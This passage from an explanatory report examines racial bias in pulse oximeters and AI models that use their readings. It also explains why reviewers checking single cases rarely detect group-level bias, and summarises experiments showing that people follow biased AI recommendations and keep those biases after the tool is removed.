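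*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one manufacturer's device, objects that the hospital studies combine many makes and models. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five models separately on 903 intensive care patients and measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on recorded race. England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied these oximeters to people with COVID-19 at home. At the same true saturation, all five gave higher readings on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average.

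This small difference had large effects. The NHS told people at home to seek medical help if their reading was 94 or lower. Among patients whose true saturation was 92 or lower, 1.2 to 26.9 percent of readings on lighter skin were above 94, depending on the oximeter model, compared with 7.6 to 62.2 percent on darker skin. False alarms were less common on darker skin. The exact rates may differ for people at home, who are less ill, and the study did not test the monitors that hospitals use.

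*Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* shows how a gap of about a point can double the risk. It takes average errors from an earlier study, in which oximeters read 1.16 points too high for Black patients and 0.44 points too high for white patients. Individual errors scatter around those averages with standard deviations of 4.48 and 3.80. If the screen shows 94, the true value is below 88 only if the reading is more than 6 points too high. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution, the probabilities are:

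Black patients: 1 − Φ((6 − 1.16) / 4.48) = 1 − Φ(1.08) ≈ 0.14

White patients: 1 − Φ((6 − 0.44) / 3.80) = 1 − Φ(1.46) ≈ 0.07

Subtracting the extra 0.72 points from every Black patient's reading would not make the risks equal. A corrected reading of 94 would still mask a true value below 88 about 11 percent of the time, because the errors for Black patients also vary more. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) found that the racial gap in average error grows as the reading falls. No single correction would be right for every patient, and race is only a rough guide to skin tone.

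### What a clinician could learn from one patient

A clinician who distrusts an oximeter reading can order an arterial blood test, but these tests are rare. In the veterans' hospitals, Valbuena and colleagues found 1.7 arterial readings per 1,000 days of oximeter monitoring for white patients and 1.5 for Black patients. A test that exposes a false reading lets the clinician treat that patient properly. The clinician can learn little about skin tone from it, because the same error occurred in 15.6 percent of the comparable readings from white patients.

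For a Black patient, an arterial test that matches the oximeter may also give less assurance that later oximeter readings are accurate. Valbuena and colleagues looked at patients who had two arterial tests on the same day. When the first test closely matched the oximeter, a later oximeter reading of 92 hid low oxygen in an estimated 2.7 percent of cases for white patients and 12.9 percent for Black patients. The estimate for Black patients is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from below zero to 29 percent.

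Clinicians who know about the problem can do more. Martin and colleagues advise them to consider the patient's other symptoms and to give more weight to changes over time than to single readings, particularly for patients with darker skin. But knowledge of the problem came from researchers who collected many pairs of readings and compared them by race or skin tone. Researchers reported racial differences in oximeter accuracy among critically ill patients as early as 1990, according to Valbuena and colleagues. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first warned about oximeter accuracy in 2021, according to MedTech Dive.

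### When a model uses the reading

Abdelqader and colleagues point out that the oximeter's error matters for every AI model that takes oxygen saturation as an input. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will deteriorate. A patient's true saturation is 87%, but the oximeter sends the model a reading of 93%, and the model reports a low risk. A nurse who doubts the result checks the bedside monitor, which also shows 93% because it relies on the same faulty measurement, so the monitor seems to confirm the model's output.

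The error can also affect a diagnosis. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to judge the severity of sleep apnoea. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) describes research from the hospital group Mass General Brigham, in which oxygen-based scoring picked up about 20 percent fewer of the breathing events visible in airflow for Black participants than for white participants. A doctor who receives only the final severity score has even less chance of noticing the error than one who watches the oxygen reading.

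Developers sometimes use oximeter readings as the correct answers when they train a model. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) did this for a model that estimates oxygen from a person's breathing. The oximeter readings were higher on average for Black people than for white people, while the model's estimates differed less between the two groups, which the paper interprets as a reduction in bias. That is plausible, but only arterial blood tests could show that the estimates were more accurate. If the model had instead copied the oximeter's error, it would have looked accurate when tested against more oximeter readings.

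Better training data can't fully correct for an inaccurate input. *Machine learning based algorithms to impute PaO2 from SpO2 values* describes models that estimate arterial oxygen pressure from oximeter readings, with blood tests as the correct answers. The neural network's typical error was still slightly larger for Black patients than for white patients (88.7 against 84.6), although differences in the patients' illnesses could also explain this gap.

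### Rules for oximeters up to 2026

The FDA recommended in 2013 that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. The agency publishes a summary when it clears a device for sale. According to a study reported by Sleep Review, only 25 percent of the summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1 percent before the recommendation.

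The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (January 2025) proposed stricter tests. Manufacturers would test each device on at least 150 people, measure their skin tone with both a colour chart and an instrument, and show that the average error varies little between skin tones. Devices that pass would carry a prominent statement on the label. The FDA also asked manufacturers to re-evaluate models already on sale, according to MedTech Dive.

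The draft is not binding, and the FDA has been slow to finish it. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed pulse oximeters only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the final version was a second-tier priority for the coming year. The proposed limit may also be too loose. Martin and colleagues note that it would accept a difference of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones, about as large as the worst difference they found.

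The international standard is even weaker. It requires tests on only 10 people and does not cover skin tone, although a revision is under way. Britain's regulator expects manufacturers to meet the standard but does not require it.

The standard also relies on a single measure of accuracy, A_RMS, which combines the average error (bias) with the scatter of individual errors (precision):

A_RMS = √(bias² + precision²)

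Martin and colleagues found that this measure barely reflects the differences between skin tones that lead to missed cases. Manufacturers still advertise it. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Philips gives its new sensor an A_RMS of 1.6 percent across diverse skin tones. A sensor could have that A_RMS with no average error and a scatter of 1.6 points, or with readings that average a full point too high and a scatter of 1.25 points. A hospital choosing between sensors would learn more from the average error and the rate of missed low oxygen for each skin tone.

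## Why a group disparity does not show in a single decision

A rate of missed cases describes a set of cases, so a single output can't show it. Suppose a model that reads scans for signs of a disease misses 10 percent of true cases in group A and 20 percent in group B. Of every 20 misses in group B, about 10 would have happened even if the model worked as well for group B as for group A, and usually nothing in the files shows which ones. A doctor who spots one of these misses can correct it, but learns very little about how the model performs for the group.

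### How many cases a reviewer would need

A reviewer could keep a tally of the model's misses in each group. Some gap will appear by chance even if the model treats both groups equally, so the reviewer needs enough cases to tell a real gap from luck. A common standard is 5 percent significance with 80 percent power. This means a 5 percent risk of seeing a gap that does not exist, and an 80 percent chance of finding one that does. The number of true cases needed in each group is:

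n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, 0.10 and 0.20, and p̄ is their average, 0.15. z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84 for the chosen significance level and power. The result is about 199 true cases per group.

Only patients who have the disease count toward the miss rate, because the model cannot miss a disease in someone who doesn't have it. If 10 percent of patients in each group have it, the reviewer needs 1,990 files per group, or 3,980 in all. At 20 files a day, that takes 199 working days. An auditor who pools the files of 50 such reviewers has enough after four days.

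A smaller gap or a smaller minority makes the task much longer, as the table shows.

| Miss rates and group sizes | Files needed | One reviewer | Auditor pooling 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 20%, equal groups | 3,980 | 199 days | 4 days |
| 10% and 20%, group B is a tenth of patients | 9,900 | 495 days | 10 days |
| 10% and 15%, equal groups | 13,720 | 686 days | 14 days |

Most reviewers rely on memory rather than a tally. In a month of 20 working days, a reviewer whose caseload is split equally between groups A and B sees about 20 true cases from each. The model misses an average of two in group A and four in group B. In roughly one month in four, group B will have no more misses than group A by chance alone.

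*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticises comparing one measured gap with a fixed threshold, because the gap may be due to chance in the sample. An example in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, taken from Langer and colleagues, shows the problem. A tool invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview. The selection rate ratio is 0.75, below the provider's standard of 0.80. But seven invitations cannot be split evenly between two groups of ten, so any split would have given a ratio of 0.75 or lower.

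### What people notice without a tally

People can overlook even a drastic change in a tool's overall accuracy. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds with the help of an AI. The participants had read that the AI was 96 percent accurate. It was right in 90 percent of the first ten cases, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and in none of the last ten. Afterwards, only six participants reported noticing that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did. The figures may not carry over to a hospital, because the AI's accuracy fell faster than it would with most real faults, and the participants knew each patient's age group and sex but lacked other information,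 such as vital signs. A fault that affects only one group would probably be harder to notice, since the tool would still work for everyone else.

The layout of the information also affects whether people notice discrimination. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes several studies in which students examined a fictional company that discriminated against women in all ten departments. Half saw the sex, performance and salary data in one large table, and the others saw the same data one department at a time. Those with the table were much more likely to spot the discrimination. A reviewer who opens one file at a time is in an even worse position than the students who saw whole departments.

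A summary can also mislead if it shows only some of the outcomes. Suppose 30 men and 10 women apply for a job, and a tool accepts half of each. The accepted group has 15 men and 5 women, which looks like a preference for men. The rejected group has the same numbers, which looks like a preference for women. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgments shift in this way. People expect equal numbers in whichever group they are shown and overlook what they could infer about the other.

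An institution also can't count on the people affected to complain. Gilbert describes research from the 1980s on 182 men and 163 women of comparable age, education, training and job level. The women earned significantly less, and most participants called sex discrimination a serious social problem, yet only 13 felt that they and all women were underpaid. Brake reviews similar findings in *Perceiving Subtle Sexism* and concludes that people miss bias against themselves more often than they imagine bias that isn't there.

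### Missing outcomes and missing comparisons

The sample-size calculation assumes that the reviewer eventually learns the truth about every file. But a patient whose disease the model missed may go to another hospital, and the reviewer then counts the miss as a correct result. Fraud investigators rarely learn about dishonest claims that nobody flagged. Without those outcomes, the reviewer cannot calculate a miss rate, no matter how many files they review.

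Outcomes known only for selected people can even suggest bias in the wrong direction. In the invented hiring example, the tool recommended 100 applicants from group A, of whom 80 were suited to the job, and 35 from group B, of whom 25 were suited. It rejected half of group B's suited applicants, compared with a fifth of group A's, but the employer never sees how those people would have performed. An employer who hired everyone the tool recommended would see only that 80 percent of the recruits from group A did well, compared with 71 percent of those from group B, and could naturally conclude that the tool was too generous to group B.

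The reviewer also cannot see how the same person would have fared if they were of another race or sex. Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, give the example of a bystander who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant but does not know how the civil servant treats everyone else. Likewise, the hiring manager sees a score of 54 but has no transcript of the same answers spoken in a different accent. The kidney reports that printed two values were a rare exception.

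Even that comparison would not have exposed the bias in the care-management score. The software did not use race, so changing the patient's recorded race would not have changed the score.

### Sensitivity and the response threshold

Langer and colleagues analyse the reviewer's task with signal detection theory. Each file gives the reviewer some evidence that the output is wrong. Wrong outputs produce more of this evidence on average, but the amounts for right and wrong outputs can overlap heavily. The reviewer reports an error when the evidence passes a certain level.

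*Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. It is the distance between the average evidence for each, in standard deviations. The *response threshold*, written c, measures how much evidence the reviewer demands, and a positive value means a leaning towards accepting the output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

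d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer disputes, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the normal curve.

Jakob and colleagues measured sensitivity and threshold for gender discrimination. Their 247 participants first learned a company's rule that an employee deserved a pay raise if the average of three performance scores was above 3.5. They then saw 256 decisions by a panel of supervisors, each with the employee's name, portrait and scores, and flagged the ones they suspected of bias. The panel had refused raises to half of the deserving women and granted raises to half of the undeserving men. Average sensitivity was 1.66 and the average threshold was 0.15, which indicates a slight tendency to judge decisions "unbiased". By the formulas above, a typical participant caught about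 75 percent of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagged about 16 percent of the just ones.

That is a fairly good result, but the participants could check every decision against a rule they knew, so they were in effect looking for inaccurate decisions. Without the scores, they could have learned at most that a third of the refusals given to women were unjust, but not which ones.

After the 256 decisions in later versions of the experiment, participants rated how often the panel had unjustly refused raises to women and to men, from 0 (never) to 6 (always). Each participant saw only one of the three patterns in the table.

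| What the panel did | Rating for women | Rating for men |
|---|---|---|
| Refused half of the deserving women and no deserving men | 3.54 | 2.31 |
| Refused half of the deserving men and no deserving women | 2.71 | 3.14 |
| Refused deserving women and men equally often | 3.29 | 2.94 |

People did partly detect the pattern from single cases, at least when the bias was enormous and they knew the rule. They also overestimated discrimination against women, rating unjust refusals as more common for women even when the panel treated the sexes equally. A reviewer's sense of how a tool treats a group may therefore depend a good deal on what the reviewer expected beforehand.

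### Why unfair outputs are harder to detect

Langer and colleagues consider the theory straightforward to apply to detecting inaccurate outputs. To detect unfair outputs, someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Each file is also likely to contain weaker evidence of unfairness than of inaccuracy, as a simple model of the hiring tool shows.

Suppose the manager forms an independent impression of each applicant and compares it with the tool's score. The gap between the two varies for many reasons, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A badly garbled recording lowers the score by 20 points, so d′ is 20 / 10 = 2. The transcription software's errors on a certain accent lower it by 4 points, so d′ is 4 / 10 = 0.4.

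How much evidence the manager should demand depends on how common errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. If we count only the costs, the formula in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* becomes:

β* = (probability the output is right / probability it is wrong) × (cost of a needless override / cost of a missed error)

Suppose nine in ten scores are sound, and missing an error is three times as bad as overriding needlessly. Then β* = 9 × 1/3 = 3, so the manager should override only when the evidence is at least three times as likely if the score is faulty as if it is sound. The table shows the results for a manager who follows this rule perfectly.

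| | Garbled recording (d′ = 2) | Accent fault (d′ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty scores the manager overrides | 67% | 0.5% |
| Sound scores the manager overrides | 6% | 0.2% |

A conscientious manager who weighs the consequences correctly would override almost none of the scores affected by the accent fault. To catch 80 percent of them, the manager would also have to override about 67 percent of the unaffected scores.

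People do not set their thresholds this precisely. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) cites experiments, some of them on quality inspection and reading dental images, in which people adjusted too little to how often errors occurred and how serious mistakes were. When errors are rare, such people would override more often than the formula recommends. They would catch some more of the accent cases but also make many needless overrides. Urging reviewers to be more suspicious has much the same effect, because it changes the threshold without strengthening the evidence. Weak evidence may partly explain why professionals in an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one.

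Better evidence would raise sensitivity, but reviewers usually learn to recognise good evidence by finding out when they were wrong. Jakob and colleagues could score their participants because they had written the rule for who deserved a raise. A hiring manager has no such rule to check decisions against. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* notes that court proceedings have no independent right answer even in principle, since the only way to check the result of one legal procedure is to hold another. It adds that a tool's provider, the organisation using it and a court may each apply a different standard of fairness. Without an agreed right answer, an institution can count how often its reviewers override the tool, but has trouble finding out which reviewers do so correctly.

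### Overriding on suspicion alone

When d′ is zero, the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones and overrides the same share of each. A reviewer who has heard that a tool is biased but sees no sign of it in the files is in this position.

Suppose a fraud model flags 30 percent of claimants in group A and 50 percent in group B, and a reviewer reverses 10 percent of all outputs at random. Among 1,000 claimants in group A, the reviewer clears 30 of the 300 the model flagged and flags 70 of the 700 it did not, so the number flagged rises to 340. Among 1,000 claimants in group B, the reviewer clears 50 and flags 50, so the number stays at 500. The gap narrows from 20 percentage points to 16, but only because more people in group A are flagged.

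In general, if the reviewer reverses a share r of the outputs, a rate p becomes:

p′ = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p

The r at the start is the same for both groups and drops out when one rate is subtracted from the other. This leaves:

p′_B − p′_A = (1 − 2r)(p_B − p_A)

With r = 0.10, the gap shrinks to 80 percent of its original size. It halves at r = 0.25 and disappears only at r = 0.50, when each claimant's outcome is as random as a coin toss.

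Random reversals also add errors whenever the tool is right more often than it is wrong. If the tool is right about 80 percent of claimants, reversing a tenth of its outputs corrects errors in 2 percent of all cases and introduces errors in 8 percent, so accuracy falls to 74 percent. Halving the gap this way would lower accuracy to 65 percent.

The same formula applies to the scans at the start of this section. If a doctor reverses a tenth of the model's results at random, the miss rate rises from 10 to 18 percent in group A and from 20 to 26 percent in group B. This narrows the gap between the groups by two points but leaves patients in both worse off.

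A suspicious reviewer would more likely just clear people in group B, like the hiring managers who invited that group's rejected applicants at random. Clearing 200 of the 500 flagged claimants would close the gap but leave about 60 percent of the wrongly flagged ones under suspicion. The reviewer would also be deciding cases by group membership.

### When one file is enough

Some discrimination is visible in a single case. Brake uses the psychologists' term *attributional ambiguity* for uncertainty about whether an outcome reflects the person or other people's prejudice. Brake makes an exception for written policies that openly discriminate and for overt expressions of prejudice. Decision-support tools can produce close equivalents of both. A formula with a race coefficient, for example, openly treats patients differently by race, although people can still disagree about whether the difference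 is justified, as they have over the kidney equation.

A language model that explains its recommendations may state a stereotype. Suppose it advises against promoting a woman because her young children will make travel hard for her, though nothing in her file suggests she is unwilling to travel. A reviewer can reject that reason without any statistics.

A direct comparison can also reveal unfairness. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* describes an experiment with salary data from ten departments of a fictional company. People easily noticed unfairness when the better-qualified sex earned less within a department. They had more difficulty when the better-qualified sex earned more, but by less than its qualifications justified. A recruiter who sees a whole shortlist might notice a woman ranked below a man with a clearly weaker CV, but would probably overlook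 a woman who ranks first by a smaller margin than she deserves.

A visible stereotype may also be only part of the problem. If the reviewer deletes the sentence about the woman's children, the model's low rating of her remains, and that rating may rest on the same assumption. A developer could train the model to stop writing such sentences without changing its ratings, and the next reviewer would see no stereotype to correct.

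## How biased recommendations change reviewers' decisions

A reviewer who can't see a tool's bias could still limit the harm by judging each case independently. Whether they can do so depends on how strongly the recommendation influences them. Two large experiments on hiring and lending measured this influence. In one, people reproduced an AI's racial preferences almost exactly. In the other, they mostly disregarded the AI, yet its preferences still affected whom they chose.

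### Choosing between equally qualified candidates

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés. For each job, a participant read a description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, two of them White and the other two Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's group. The fifth was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded every trial in which a participant chose that person. Each remaining shortlist therefore had either two White candidates and one non-White candidate, or the reverse.

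To make the four qualified candidates equally strong, the researchers had a language model write work histories, asked 40 other people to rate them, and used the four with the most similar ratings for each job. They indicated race through names and memberships, such as a place on the committee of a Black student union. All the candidates had men's names.

Participants first screened candidates for one job without AI. For three more jobs, a simulated AI recommended some of the candidates. Its recommendations were racially unbiased for one job, moderately biased for another and severely biased for the third. The severe version recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. For the moderate version, the researchers measured how often three real language models favored White candidates, then had the simulated AI favor either White candidates or those of the other race at that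 rate.

Half of the 16 occupations were well paid, such as nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper. The table shows the chance, estimated from 1,526 completed scenarios, that a participant chose two White candidates and one non-White candidate.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| No racial preference | 49% | 54% |
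| Moderate preference for White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severe preference for White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderate preference for non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe preference for non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

When the bias was moderate, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the AI's. For high-status jobs, for example, the AI favoured White candidates about 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time. Participants followed the AI slightly less closely only when it always favoured one group. Not every comparison in the table is statistically significant. For high-status jobs, the difference between participants' choices with an AI that had no preference and with one that moderately favoured non-White candidates narrowly missed significance.

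All four candidates could do the job, so a participant could give good reasons for choosing any three of them, and a supervisor who checked the shortlist would find nothing wrong with it. The discrimination appears only in the totals across shortlists. When the AI showed a severe preference for White candidates in high-status jobs, participants chose an average of 1.90 of the two White candidates and 1.10 of the two non-White candidates. Those are selection rates of 95 and 55 percent, so the ratio of the non-White rate to the White rate was 0.58. It was 0.71 under the moderate preference and 1.01 without AI.

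### Participants who thought little of the advice

Afterwards, participants rated the quality of the recommendations and how important they had been. Even those who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. In this group, recommendations that severely favored non-White candidates lowered the chance of a mostly White shortlist for high-status jobs by 44.6 percentage points.

People who said the recommendations had not been important to them shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when the severe preference matched common stereotypes, favoring White candidates for high-status jobs and non-White candidates for low-status ones. Their choices shifted by 49.3 points when the preference ran against those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical pattern was more obvious. If so, reviewers may be least able to resist a bias they have never heard of.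 This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated the recommendations' importance only after they had finished choosing.

Hiring experience, familiarity with AI, stated beliefs about race and scores on an implicit association test did not help predict who would follow the AI. The test is a timed sorting exercise that measures how readily a person links a race with high or low status. Taking it before the screening rather than after seemed to make choices about 13 percent less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

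The conditions of this experiment made it unusually easy for the AI to influence people. The participants were members of the public who earned the same $8.65 whatever they chose, and nobody got or lost a job. Participants who saw no difference between the candidates also lost nothing by following the advice. The AI would probably have had less influence if some of the qualified candidates had been much better than others. Still, employers often choose between applicants who are about equally good, and a biased tool could push many of those choices in the same direction.

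### An experiment with hiring and lending professionals

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for the study reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers first had 528 members of the public play the part of applicants. They measured how well each applicant added up numbers for five minutes. They also gave each applicant a loan of 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and recorded how much the applicant chose to repay.

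The human-resources professionals then chose whom to hire for the adding task, and the bankers chose whom to lend to. Each professional picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen listed each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

About a third of the professionals worked without AI, about a third had a "generic" AI that used all six facts, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a separate grade for each characteristic, such as two plus signs for being male, so users could see the bias in each case as easily as a race coefficient in a printed formula.

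This information did not make the professionals more likely to reject the discriminatory advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, they chose the recommended applicant about 55 percent of the time, little more than the 50 percent expected if they had ignored it. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. According to the project's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the two groups also rated their AIs as equally fair. People who said they had relied more on the AI did not follow it more often.

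The professionals would have earned more by following either AI. Bankers who used the generic AI chose applicants who repaid 109.8 units on average, while the applicants it recommended repaid 119.8. Bankers without AI got back 109.1, about what they would have received by choosing at random. The AI's advantage may be exaggerated because the researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants.

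### How the professionals' choices shifted

Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women. With the generic AI, they favoured men over women and became less likely to choose Italians.

The full report qualifies the gender result. The reversal appears among male professionals, and the AI's gender grades influenced choices only marginally. Its nationality grades more clearly shifted choices towards Germans, so the evidence that the AI's bias affected decisions is stronger for nationality. The gender result is also hard to interpret because the AI's preference for men worked against the professionals' own preference for women. Someone who saw only the final totals could conclude that a discriminatory tool had made hiring fairer.

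Before they saw any applicants, 60 percent of the professionals said they preferred Germans, and only 10 percent called nationality irrelevant. Both German and Italian professionals tended to favour applicants of their own nationality. The fair AI did not remove the German professionals' bias against Italian applicants. Gaudeul and colleagues also considered whether a fair AI might help people discriminate more precisely by giving them a neutral baseline to adjust, but they found no sign of this. People's own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

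Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that reviewers may also leave a bias uncorrected because they see their role as representing their employer and are unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The EU Policy Lab reports that the interviewees often put company interests ahead of fairness. These goals conflicted in this experiment, because the bankers' generic AI recommended applicants who repaid more than those the fair AI recommended (119.8 units against 114.9). A reviewer who thinks mainly of the employer's returns has little reason to override such a tool, even after noticing that it discriminates.

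The interviewees also thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI. But they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions had been right. The thirteen interviewees were volunteers and can't represent their profession, but their wish for feedback is easy to understand given how the bankers performed.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

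Researchers describe two main ways people misuse automated advice: automation bias and selective adherence. Automation bias can set in because accepting a label such as "positive" takes less work than examining the evidence behind it. After the tool has been right several times, examining the evidence may seem unnecessary. Reviewers then make the same mistakes as the tool, whatever they personally believe.

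*Selective adherence* means following a recommendation when it agrees with one's own beliefs or preferences and overriding it when it does not. This particularly harms case-by-case correction. For example, a manager who already doubts applicants with foreign accents would accept their low scores and question their high ones. The manager would override the tool often, but in the wrong cases. Gaudeul and colleagues point out that biased advice can also strengthen a prejudice by giving it apparently objective support.

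Selective adherence means that recommendations influence a reviewer more when they favour one group than when they favour another, for example by 10 percentage points when they favour Germans and not at all when they favour Italians. It is easy to confuse with a preference for one group. Suppose a reviewer working alone picks the German applicant over the Italian in 60 percent of pairs, and any recommendation raises the recommended applicant's chance of being picked by 5 percentage points. The reviewer will agree with 65 percent of recommendations for Germans and 45 percent of those for Italians, even though both kinds have the same effect.

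The Joint Research Centre's study concludes that its participants showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use automated advice, and that they followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched their preferences. But their preferences affected their decisions about as much with an AI as without one, which looks more like a constant preference than selective adherence. The generic AI's stronger effect on male professionals does fit selective adherence. Overall, the study is better evidence that reviewers' biases persist when they use AI than that reviewers follow its recommendations selectively.

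Automation bias doesn't perfectly describe the résumé experiment either. Participants who followed the AI may have read every résumé carefully and found no reason to prefer anyone. The candidates were equally good, so more scrutiny would not have revealed a better one. Noticing the AI's pattern might have helped. Wilson and colleagues cite a smaller hiring experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on the AI when they noticed its bias. By contrast, the European professionals did not rely less on the AI, even though the researchers had told them about its bias.

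### Why weak influence still passes on bias

A simple model helps to compare the two experiments. Suppose a reviewer follows the tool in a share f of cases, chosen without regard to whether it is right, and otherwise decides alone. If the tool favours a group at rate t and the reviewer alone would favour it at rate s, the final rate is:

p = f × t + (1 − f) × s

In the résumé experiment, when the AI had a severe preference for White candidates in high-status jobs, t was 100 percent, s was 49.3 percent and p was 90.4 percent, which gives an f of 0.81. The severe preference for non-White candidates (t = 0, p = 9.3 percent) also gives 0.81. For the European professionals, t is 100 percent for the recommended applicant, s is about 50 percent and p is about 55 percent, so f is only 0.10. This may be an overestimate, because the applicants the AI recommended often had qualities the professionals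 liked anyway.

If the reviewer alone would treat both groups equally, the gap between the groups becomes f times the tool's gap. For the invented hiring tool, the 15-point gap in selection rates would shrink to about 12 points with f at 0.81 and to 1.5 points with f at 0.10. Weak influence therefore reduces the bias without eliminating it, and the reviewer also loses most of the benefit of the tool's good advice, as did the bankers who could have earned more.

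The experiments differed in too many ways to show why one AI had so much more influence than the other. The most likely reason is that the American participants had four equally good candidates, so the recommendation was the most useful difference between them. The European professionals, by contrast, had six facts about each applicant and had just seen a table of their own stated preferences. The format also differed, because the AI in the résumé experiment recommended candidates, while the European professionals had to compare two columns of grades.

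### Bias that remains after the AI is gone

If a biased tool affects only the decisions it supports, an institution can stop the harm by switching it off. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested whether people keep making the tool's mistakes after they stop using it.

Participants looked at images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and decided whether each patient had a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark, and for the other half, it was positive if most were light. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly, but it always gave the wrong label when 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light. People could classify these samples fairly easily without help. The table shows how often participants misclassified them in two of the experiments, each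 with just under 200 participants.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In Experiment 2, people who had used the AI still made more than three times as many of these errors after it was removed as people who had never used it. In Experiment 3, switching off the AI did not significantly reduce people's error rate. Practising alone first did not protect people either, since those who began without the AI made few errors until they received its advice and then made as many as those who had started with it.

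Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough to prevent this. In Experiment 3, about 81 percent of participants said they had detected errors in its recommendations. The effect also extended to samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, for which the rule gave no answer. People who had used the AI tended to classify these samples in the direction of its earlier mistakes. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may need time to return to careful checking, or that they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The results for the evenly divided samples favour the second explanation.

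The participants were students and online volunteers classifying coloured squares. Nobody has shown in a similar experiment that recruiters keep rejecting the same people after they stop using a biased hiring tool. Expertise may not protect people much from biased advice while they are using the tool, since Adam and colleagues found that such advice swayed experts as well as laypeople in simulated mental-health emergencies.

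In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), a follow-up with the same task, students who received no information about the AI's accuracy got 29 percent of the critical samples wrong with its help and 19 percent wrong afterwards. They estimated that the AI was wrong about 22 percent of the time, close to the true figure of 17 percent, but still followed it on critical samples, which it always got wrong. In the later experiments, a warning about AI errors reduced the carried-over bias, but people who had used the AI still made more errors than those who had worked without it.

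### Changes in a reviewer's first impression

People can also absorb a bias while still using the tool. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder. The first participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An AI trained on their answers exaggerated this bias, answering "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

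New participants then gave their own answer to each group of faces, saw the AI's answer, and could change their minds. Before any exposure to the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time. During the sessions with the AI, they did so in 56.3 percent of their first answers, which they gave before seeing the AI's. That share rose from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials to 61.4 percent in the last. Seeing other people's answers did not produce this increase. Participants gave these first answers between exposures to the AI, so the experiment doesn't show how long the change would last.

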